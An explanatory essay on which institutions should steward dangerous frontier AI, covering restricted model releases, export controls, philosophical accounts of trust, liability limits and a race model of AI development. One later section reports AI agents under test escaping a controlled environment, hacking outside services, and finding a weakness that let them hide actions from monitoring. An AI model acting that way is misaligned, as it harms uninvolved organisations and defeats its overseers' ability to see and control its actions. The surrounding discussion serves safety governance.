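# Governments, private firms and international bodies as stewards of dangerous AI: whom to trust, and on what grounds

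## What is an AI steward, and who holds that role now?

An AI steward is whoever decides how to build, secure, use and share an AI system that could do mass harm. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines AI governance as the study and shaping of the norms, laws, processes and institutions that affect AI. A central question in that field is who should be a steward, and on what grounds others could trust them. The usual candidates are national governments, private AI companies, and international bodies such as those of the United Nations. Similar arguments arose over nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and hazardous industries. With AI, private companies have built most of the advanced systems, and governments and international bodies are still working out how much control to take.

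The AI systems at issue are frontier systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm, for instance by helping a user attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. A system can have such a capability even if nobody has misused it yet and its developer never intended it. There is no agreed point at which an ability becomes dangerous. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by 40 experts, comes close to a definition when it describes capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure in the wrong hands. It also notes that leading developers have begun to hold back models that cross the developers' own risk thresholds, and that no independent body verifies those thresholds. Developers who set these thresholds already exercise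 part of a steward's power.

### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic attributed these skills to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning, and had not built it as a specialised hacking tool.

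Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers obtained a comparable model. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called this a departure from how companies had previously released proprietary frontier models.

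Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with US officials, but the company chose the first users itself. A commentator in UN Today observed that a private company had made this decision with no government mandate and no international oversight. A hospital in Nairobi that ran one of the affected operating systems would have depended on Anthropic's choice but had no say in it.

### Four powers and their present holders

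Anthropic's choice in April was about access, one of four powers a steward can hold. Someone must also decide whether to build a system and how capable to make it. Someone must secure it, which includes guarding the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can run) and maintaining the safeguards that block dangerous requests. Someone may also oversee the people who do these things and correct their work. In medicine, different parties hold these powers: a company develops a drug, a pharmacy keeps it locked up, a doctor decides which patient gets it, and a regulator oversees all of them.

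Private firms hold nearly all of the power to build AI. The United Nations panel reports that 91% of the notable AI models of 2025 came from the private sector. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of them, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also has 75% of the computing capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. The builders depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia in the United States designs advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia makes them, and ASML in Europe makes the machines that print them. The panel gives these steps as examples where a single provider has 80% or more of the world market. A government with authority over such a supplier can therefore slow a foreign developer without building anything itself.

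The firm that made a model is also mainly responsible for securing it, but how much the firm can do depends on how it releases the model. If it keeps the weights on its own servers, it can watch for misuse and cut off a user. If it publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the firm can neither see nor stop this. The panel rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones. Even a firm that keeps the weights to itself therefore can't be sure of controlling what people do with the model.

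Control over who could use a model was the most contested power of 2026. In June Anthropic released two further models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

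The department lifted the controls on June 30, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Mythos 5 became available again only to US organisations that the federal government had approved, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, but warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

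Firms decide on access by default, but these events show that the US government can overrule them by order within days, or get what it wants by asking. By October, firms were to some degree making these decisions again. On October 6, Anthropic announced three tiers of access to its strongest cyber capabilities and invited security professionals to apply to it.

Governments claim oversight more readily than any other power, but they exercise it unevenly. Companies must disclose some information by law, but the United Nations panel found that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It added that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the field. In June 2026, US President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for vetting the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary,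 and the Associated Press noted at the start of July that officials had not finished designing the framework. A voluntary White House Accord with six technology companies followed in September.

Other governments have passed binding rules. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment working paper, contrasts the European Union's AI Act, which backs its duties with fines, with Chinese rules meant mainly to control information. Governments are also customers, and can negotiate the terms on which a company will serve them. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over such terms in 2026.

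### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations' role is to inform governments about AI and bring them together. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created two bodies to do this. The UN does not build frontier AI or control access to it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They synthesise existing research in an annual summary report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and they may add briefs on single themes. The terms do not entitle the panel to test models, inspect laboratories or demand company records. It therefore has to rely largely on what others disclose, which is awkward because the panel itself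 found that developers know far more about their systems than anyone else does.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Its co-chairs write a summary, and the co-chairs of the second meeting will also consult governments on shared priorities. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, neither the panel nor the dialogue will set rules or enforce standards. The General Assembly limited both to non-military AI. At the opening of the first dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out that military and non-military AI are hard to separate, since the same models and chips "have moved into the battlefield" (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Both mandates come up for review in 2027.

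The United States, which has the most frontier developers, opposed even this modest arrangement. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. American institutions produced more than half of the notable models of 2025, so a UN body would need American cooperation to do more than advise.

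The first dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, and finds little agreement among them on principles. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. According to the same article, real commitments were most likely on wider access to AI technology. That fits the written submissions before the meeting, in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first and most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva the same week that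 agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

### States, firms, international bodies and mixtures of them

A state acts as steward when a government or one of its agencies makes the decisions. It can use laws, orders and purchases, or it can nationalise, which means owning or directly controlling the developers or their systems. A private steward is a company that makes the decisions because it owns the system, within legal limits. An international steward is an organisation that states create by agreement, and it has only the powers they give it.

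Actual arrangements often mix these. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts rather than a seizure. By that definition, he thinks it has already started. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake, and India may take a small share in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Kalash thinks public shareholdings could let citizens share in the gains but also create a conflict of interest, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once may be lenient with the company it partly owns.

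International arrangements can also combine several institutions. In 2023 three founders of OpenAI proposed a body for the most powerful AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Within a year, according to *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, the search for a single institution had faded, and many observers expected several overlapping ones, with none in charge of the rest. The working paper lists four jobs for these institutions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, spreading the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. The UN panel works on scientific understanding, and the dialogue lets governments discuss standards and benefits, but neither has any means of enforcing collective security.

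### Why the question is comparative

If Anthropic should not have chosen the first users of Mythos Preview, either someone else had to choose them or no one did. The US government could have drawn up the list, as it did for Mythos 5 in June. A UN agency would have needed powers that no UN body now has. Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over this kind of work, but no such body existed in April. A general release would have let all users decide for themselves, including those who meant harm.

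A company that refuses to build the system may avoid the problem for itself, but the world would still need somebody to stop every other developer, and whoever could do that would hold a very large share of the steward's power. Delay also has consequences. Anthropic expected comparable capabilities to spread before long, and the commentator in UN Today thought that freely available equivalents of the best models might be less than a year away.

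A fault in one candidate is therefore not enough reason by itself to prefer another. Evidence that companies cut corners on safety supports government control only if governments would cut fewer, and the same test applies to evidence of government failure used to argue for company control. The comparison also has to be between institutions as they are or could plausibly become, since an ideal regulator will always look better than a real company. Different candidates can also hold different powers. For example, someone could want firms to build AI, a national agency to control access to it, and an international body to inspect both the firms and the agency.

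### Four tests

Four tests let us compare the candidates on equal terms. One is competence, the ability to understand a system and do the job well. In April, that meant whoever controlled access to the model had to know which software mattered most and whether the people receiving the model could keep it safe.

Motive concerns what a steward stands to gain or lose by its decisions, and how closely those gains and losses match the public's. For example, Amazon's cloud business was both a launch partner for Mythos Preview and Anthropic's main supplier of computing. A sceptic may see favouritism in the choice of Amazon, though a defender can answer that any sensible list of partners would include a company that runs so many of the world's servers.

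Accountability means that others can set standards for a power-holder, learn what it did and impose a penalty. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws its partners had fixed. The report would help others learn what Anthropic did, but it would not give anyone the authority to set standards beforehand or punish a bad choice afterwards.

Durability is the likelihood that a commitment will survive a change of leaders, market conditions or government. The controls of June 12 lasted less than three weeks. Within six months, Anthropic went from restricting Mythos Preview to offering tiered access to a successor, Mythos 5.1, although it had said from the start that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. A steward may have good reason to relax a rule, so an early change does not prove that it broke a promise. But people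 who rely on the rule need to know who can change it and how quickly.

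## What is the difference between trusting an institution and its being trustworthy?

Trust is an attitude held by the person who depends on a steward, while trustworthiness is a fact about the steward, namely whether it is competent, reliable and suitably motivated in the matter at hand. People can misplace both trust and mistrust, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives an example of each in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009). Professional investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents in Britain and Germany refused the MMR vaccine and risked measles for their own and others' children.

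O'Neill concludes that people should aim to trust only the trustworthy, rather than simply to trust more, since swindlers also benefit from more trust. Opinion polls are little help because they record whom other people trust, and those people may be wrong. She recommends looking for evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation, and judging particular claims and commitments instead of whole professions. On this view, "Can we trust AI companies?" is too broad a question. Evidence could help to answer a narrower one, such as whether a particular company will keep its model's weights away from thieves.

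### Trust and reliance

Much of the modern philosophy of trust starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). A customer may rely on a shopkeeper not to poison the food because a poisoning would ruin his profits. She trusts him if she also counts on him to want his customers unharmed. Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they had relied on his routine and not on his good will.

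People can also rely on someone they have stopped trusting. In Baier's example, customers still rely on the only local shop after it has sold poisoned food. Similarly, the hospital in Nairobi that ran software with flaws known to Anthropic depended on the company's choices whether or not it trusted the company. Baier later made clear in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997) that trust need not begin with a voluntary choice, so the hospital could come to trust Anthropic without ever having agreed to depend on it. But its dependence alone would not show that it trusted the company.

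Baier also describes trust as a relation in which A entrusts B with some valued thing C and gives B some discretion in caring for it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind her intentions, because nobody entrusted her with the decor. Likewise, people could trust a company to guard a model's weights without trusting it to decide which countries may use the model. A steward can therefore betray trust by doing more than it was entrusted to do, as well as by doing its job badly.

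### Goodwill, interest and commitment

Baier's account fits friends and shopkeepers better than corporations, and philosophers have looked for other grounds for trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin bases it on interest. He argues that I trust you when I think you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. Hardin calls this "encapsulating" my interests in yours. An AI company that hopes to sell to hospitals for decades has such a reason to protect them. It has less reason to protect people who will never be its customers, and the reason disappears if the company expects to go bankrupt or be taken over before the harm occurs.

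Hardin's account also requires people to know something about the other party's interests. He therefore concluded, in a passage quoted in *Finding Trust in Government*, that most people in a large modern society cannot trust their government, because of what trust is and how little they can know. The same difficulty applies to large companies, whose plans are often secret. Another critic, Lawrence Becker, complained that interest-based trust is only knowledge of other people and power over them. Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, calls this a great oversimplification.

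Katherine Hawley explained trust in terms of commitment rather than interest or goodwill. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it. To distrust her is to believe that she has the commitment but not rely on her to meet it. If a colleague regularly brings too much lunch, you may rely on the leftovers, but she lets you down by finishing her lunch only if she has promised you some. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, adds that she must act because of the commitment. Suppose a company promises to hold back a dangerous model, forgets the promise, and then holds the model back because it has run short of servers. The company has done what it promised, but it has given nobody a reason to trust its next promise.

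Commitment is the easiest of the three grounds for an outsider to examine, since companies publish policies, governments pass laws and states sign treaties. But a steward judged on its commitments could avoid the charge of untrustworthiness by promising very little. Bennett's partial answer is that a company takes on legal commitments by choosing to operate where the law applies, though this helps only where there is a law.

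### Can anyone trust an institution?

In *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Hawley doubted that institutions are proper objects of trust and tentatively argued that we need only reliability from them. The idea of trustworthiness is useful between individuals because nobody has a general duty to be reliable in every way that matters to others, and the word identifies the cases where someone does have a duty to be reliable. But she thought we can simply demand that public institutions be reliable in whatever matters to us. When one fails, we can be angry with the people who designed, ran or supervised it. She compared an organisation's statement to a reading from a complex machine, where we blame the makers and operators if the reading is wrong.

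Bennett distinguishes relying on an institution from trusting it. A corrupt politician may rely on weak courts to let him go free, but he does not trust them. Someone may rely on drug companies to produce a vaccine quickly for profit without trusting the companies. We also can't always reduce trust in an institution to trust in its staff. Good people may work in an organisation too dysfunctional to keep its commitments, and confidence in a well-run organisation can survive a change of personnel. Bennett thinks an institution can be a fit object of trust without having feelings, as long as it can make commitments, act on them and respond to reasons that others give it.

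Two related works support him. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness* (2019) treats judging officials as judging which commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them. In a doctoral thesis, Clark (2024) argues that a business can be trustworthy when it recognises the obligations it creates by inviting others to rely on it. This argument would cover a developer that urges hospitals to build its model into their systems.

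The disagreement matters in practice for dangerous AI because we usually judge reliability from performance over many similar cases, and there are very few catastrophes to judge from. A steward that has gone five years without a disaster may have been careful or lucky. Evidence about its commitments, and about how it behaved when keeping them meant giving something up, can partly make up for the short record. But Hawley's demand for reliability is still useful, because a sincere commitment without locks, trained staff and working procedures will not keep a model's weights safe.

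### Designing for knaves

An older tradition tries to make good government depend less on good character. In an essay from the 1740s, the Scottish philosopher David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to suppose every man a knave, with no aim but his private interest, so that institutions would still work when a knave took office. He did not believe that all men were knaves, and he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. James Madison applied similar thinking to the American constitution in the *Federalist* essays, arguing that each branch of government should have both the means and the personal motive to resist the others.

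Hardin (2002), in *Liberal distrust*, argues that political and economic liberalism both began with distrust. Warren, in *Introduction*, notes that more democracy has meant more oversight of authorities and less trust in them. The same distrust is found throughout public choice, the study of politics that assumes officials and voters respond to their own incentives. Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, considers who guards the guardians to be the central question in that field.

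Under the knave principle, we judge an office by what it would allow its worst plausible holder to do. Applied fairly, the principle covers company directors, ministers and international inspectors alike. A company with a conscientious founder would fail this test if the founder's successor could publish a dangerous model's weights on his own authority, and a government agency would fail it if a minister could secretly turn the model against his opponents.

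The usual objection is that treating people as knaves can make them behave like knaves. The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1997 that a constitution written for knaves crowds out civic virtue. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) provided some of the best-known evidence. When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they went on doing so after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had felt an obligation to the staff and now saw lateness as a service they could buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who are monitored and constrained get no chance to prove that they are trustworthy.

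O'Neill describes similar damage in public services, where professionals focus on filling in forms and neglect patients. She thinks poor accountability systems can make people less trustworthy by rewarding the wrong conduct. In an AI company, heavy penalties for reported faults could lead engineers to stop reporting them, and the company would lose warnings that no outside inspector could supply.

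Madison's design suggests a reply. Ahrens observes that the *Federalist* aimed for a government people could trust, although the system itself ran on distrust, self-interest and ambition. Checks need not treat every act as suspect. A rule that two independent bodies must approve the release of dangerous weights constrains a rare and irreversible act, and leaves engineers free to use their judgement in daily work. The day-care fine is a poor model for such a rule because it replaced an obligation with a small payment. If a check does reduce goodwill somewhat, that loss is worth accepting where one knave could cause mass harm.

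### Coleman's condition

How sure must anyone be before trusting a steward? The social scientist Diego Gambetta, whom *The practice of trust* quotes, wrote that we trust a person when we think the probability that he will act well is high enough for us to consider cooperating. The sociologist James Coleman (1990), in *Foundations of Social Theory*, gave a formula for "high enough". Let p be the chance that the other party honours the trust, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. The expected gain from trusting is pG and the expected loss is (1 − p)L. Trust pays when the gain is larger, which is the same as:

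p/(1 − p) > L/G

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 99 units and the system's benefits are worth 1 unit. The ratio of loss to gain, L/G, is then 99, so p, the probability that the steward acts well, must exceed 0.99 for the expected gain to outweigh the expected loss. If p is 0.95, the expected gain is 0.95 units and the expected loss is 4.95, which leaves a net expected loss of 4 units.

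The formula assumes that people who refuse to trust gain and lose nothing. That holds for a lender who can keep his money in a drawer. With frontier AI, refusing one steward may mean that a worse one holds the system, or that anyone can download it. If the expected loss from that alternative is 20 units, the steward with a 95% chance is much the better choice, although it fails Coleman's test. With the same stakes, any steward with a chance above 79% would be better than the alternative. All the available stewards may fail Coleman's test, and people then have to compare them with one another.

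Choosing the least bad steward still leaves an expected loss, so the options are worth improving. Baier's question about what we are entrusting suggests reducing the possible loss by giving a steward control of only part of the system, or by letting others reverse its decisions. Cutting that loss from 99 to 9 lowers Coleman's original threshold for trust from 0.99 to 0.9.

The numbers also suggest more precision than the evidence can support. With a loss of 99, trust is justified if the probability that the steward is trustworthy is 0.995 but not if it is 0.98, and no record of AI stewardship is long enough to tell those two apart. Coleman's truster bears both the gain and the loss, whereas the gains from an AI steward may go to its own customers or citizens and the losses to people elsewhere.

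### Evidence about companies, states and international agencies

AI developers can make evidence easier to obtain by making claims that others can check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues (2020) call a claim verifiable if evidence and argument can bear on how likely it is to be true. They recommend independent audits, rewards for people who find flaws, records that let others trace how a system was developed, and better measurement of the computing power that projects use. The claim "We take security seriously" is almost impossible to check, so it is much less useful than "No organisation outside this list has used the model since April", which an auditor with access to the logs could find false.

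An auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety policy without showing that the policy was adequate, and people must still decide whether to trust the auditor. O'Neill adds that accountability is meant both to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give the public evidence it can understand. A technical audit may give a company that reason without giving a hospital manager any evidence they can use.

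For an AI company, the best evidence of trustworthiness would be a promise that it kept at real cost, confirmed by somebody it did not choose or pay. Anthropic's decision not to put Mythos Preview on general sale is some evidence, because the company gave up possible sales, but it is weaker because the restriction also brought publicity and early access for business partners. Companies can also win trust without deserving it, through a famous brand or a pleasant product. A chatbot's good manners are no evidence of how well its maker guards the model's weights. Baier warned in her Tanner Lectures that exploitation can go unnoticed for long periods "because it is bland and friendly".

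A state can show that it is trustworthy if its courts or legislature have overruled the executive in security matters, and if it has enough technical staff to test what developers tell it. Publicly admitting its mistakes would be evidence of honesty. People can trust a state out of patriotism or respect for office without any of this evidence, and secrecy can preserve their trust by hiding failures.

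An international agency would earn trust by inspecting powerful members as strictly as weak ones and publishing findings that the powerful members dislike. It would also need money and access that those members could not easily withdraw. Near-universal membership may give an agency legitimacy, but it does not prove competence. Neither does a clean record if the agency has never held the power in question, just as the United Nations has never held power over frontier AI.

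Simion and Willard-Kyle argue that we are entitled to trust someone to do what an operative norm requires, even without evidence that they will, unless we have grounds for doubt. This could justify trusting a pharmacist we have never met. It gives less support for trusting AI stewards, because many of their safety commitments are voluntary and may have no settled norm behind them.

Habit can also produce trust. C. Thi Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an unquestioning attitude*, describes a form of trust in which we rely on something and stop asking whether it is reliable. Such trust saves effort, and nobody could get through a day without some of it. But a hospital that has used the same AI system for years may have stopped checking who now controls it and on what terms.

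## Do private firms have enough reason to prevent catastrophic harm?

Private firms have strong reasons to prevent harm that they would have to pay for. A developer whose model leaked hospital records could expect lawsuits and lost customers. Hardin's account of trust is based on interests of this kind. These reasons weaken when the harm is very large, because a firm cannot lose more than it has, and when a careful firm fears that a rival will overtake it.

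### How much of the harm a firm counts

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it, such as the smoke that a factory's neighbours breathe. Courts can correct many harmful externalities by making the firm responsible pay for the damage. This remedy fails in a catastrophe because the damage exceeds what the firm can pay.

Let x be the care a developer takes, for example in testing a model or guarding its weights. Care costs c(x) and lowers p(x), the probability of a catastrophe that would cause a loss L. Society does best with the level of care that minimises

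c(x) + p(x)L

A firm with assets A can lose at most A, however large the harm. If it considers only its own money, it chooses the level of care that minimises

c(x) + p(x)min(L, A)

where min(L, A) is the smaller of the two amounts. When the firm could pay for all the harm, the two sums are the same. When it could not, it takes too little care.

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm (L), of which the firm would bear $1 trillion (A). Without precautions the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and each $1 billion spent on precautions halves it. Society does best if the firm spends about $6.1 billion, which cuts the chance to 0.014%. The firm does best by spending only about $2.8 billion, which leaves the chance ten times as high. Spending another $1 billion would reduce the world's expected loss by about $7 billion, but the firm's own expected loss by only $0.7 billion.

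Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay a court's judgment "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects incentives. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost others $100,000 exactly like one that would cost them $30,000. He therefore takes too little care, and he may also take up an activity that he ought to leave alone. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. A firm also has no financial reason to pay for measures that would limit the loss from a disaster to $2 trillion if that loss would still bankrupt it.

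People who run companies care about more than the companies' assets. They can go to prison, and a large enough catastrophe could kill them and their families. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) showed that some risk-averse people who can't pay for all the harm they cause may take more care than people who can. That result is less reassuring for a large listed company, because its shareholders can spread their money over many firms.

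AI can also have positive externalities. A firm whose AI helped to cure a disease would collect only part of the benefit, so if firms had to pay for all the harm they caused, they might hold back systems that would do more good than harm. This is a good reason not to punish every accident as heavily as possible, but it doesn't make firms careful about the largest accidents.

### The race to be first

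Competition can make firms less careful even when they would suffer from a disaster themselves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

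A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The last number in the model, µ, is the highest capability a team can have. If µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting safety, but if µ is small, a slight cut in safety can win the race.

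The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose that there are n teams and that none of them knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut has made disaster more likely by ε. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

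se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

Teams choose complete safety if µ is at least e times the number of teams. When µ and e both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams choose 0.2. The three extra teams raise the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

Knowing more about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

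| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. But if enmity (e) and µ are both low, making capabilities public can be safer than each team knowing only its own. When teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, adding teams can also reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team with no need to gamble. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

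These results depend on strong assumptions. In the model, the race has one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount. All teams feel the same enmity, and their capabilities are independent. There is no regulator, and customers do not reward safety. Real firms release many AI models and can charge more for safer ones, so the percentages are not forecasts.

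The model is more useful for showing which changes would help. Disaster is already the worst outcome for every team in it, so bigger fines would not be enough to end the race. Less enmity between teams would help, as would mergers in most cases. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium. To do so, they would need to know whether their rivals were keeping to a safety standard, which is different from knowing how capable the rivals' systems are.

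### AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of a controlled environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The same month, an outside firm that tests OpenAI's models told OpenAI that a configuration mistake had given models access to the public internet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

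By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). The harm was an externality, since it fell on organisations that had no part in OpenAI's decisions about testing. Amodei accepted that nobody had been hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A firm worth $1 trillion could still pay for that. Damage greater than the firm's worth would raise the judgment-proof problem, in which liability deters too little because the firm cannot pay in full.

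An accident does not prove that a firm took too little care, because even the best level of care leaves some risk. The flaws found when OpenAI looked harder are better evidence. It had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments, and they found flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate pilot review, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes. Some worthwhile precautions were evidently available before the accidents. They look more obvious in hindsight than they were, but a firm that expected to pay for all the possible harm would have had more reason to search for them earlier.

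### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) were still on hold. It paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

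On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, though no incident had prompted the delay. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees, although smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

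These decisions by OpenAI and Anthropic count against the simplest version of the judgment-proof argument, in which a firm does only what protects its assets, because both companies gave up time in a market where time is valuable. But OpenAI acted after accidents had already brought it public scrutiny, and a firm concerned only with its own money might have done the same. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of concern for safety, if the delay was real and hurt its business.

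Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, questions both points. Outsiders saw neither the original date nor the training schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. However, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its October flotation, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also told investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

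Company leaders also asked for limits on the whole industry. On September 12, after Amodei called for a slower pace, the four biggest AI developers endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to an Axios column that Ya Libnan reposted as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

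The race model explains why a firm might ask for a law while it continues to compete, since each firm might prefer a slower race but lose by slowing down alone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over testing do not fall behind. According to a report that Fudan University summarised, a laboratory that paused alone would likewise lose ground without achieving its wider safety aims.

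David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry instead of the public, because large firms can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones can't. A law that applied only to the most capable models would partly meet his objection. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training or release would apply only to those models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The firms' motives may be mixed, but a rule that helps a large company can still protect the public. By the end of November, however, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had followed, and the firms remained free to speed up again.

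### Reputation

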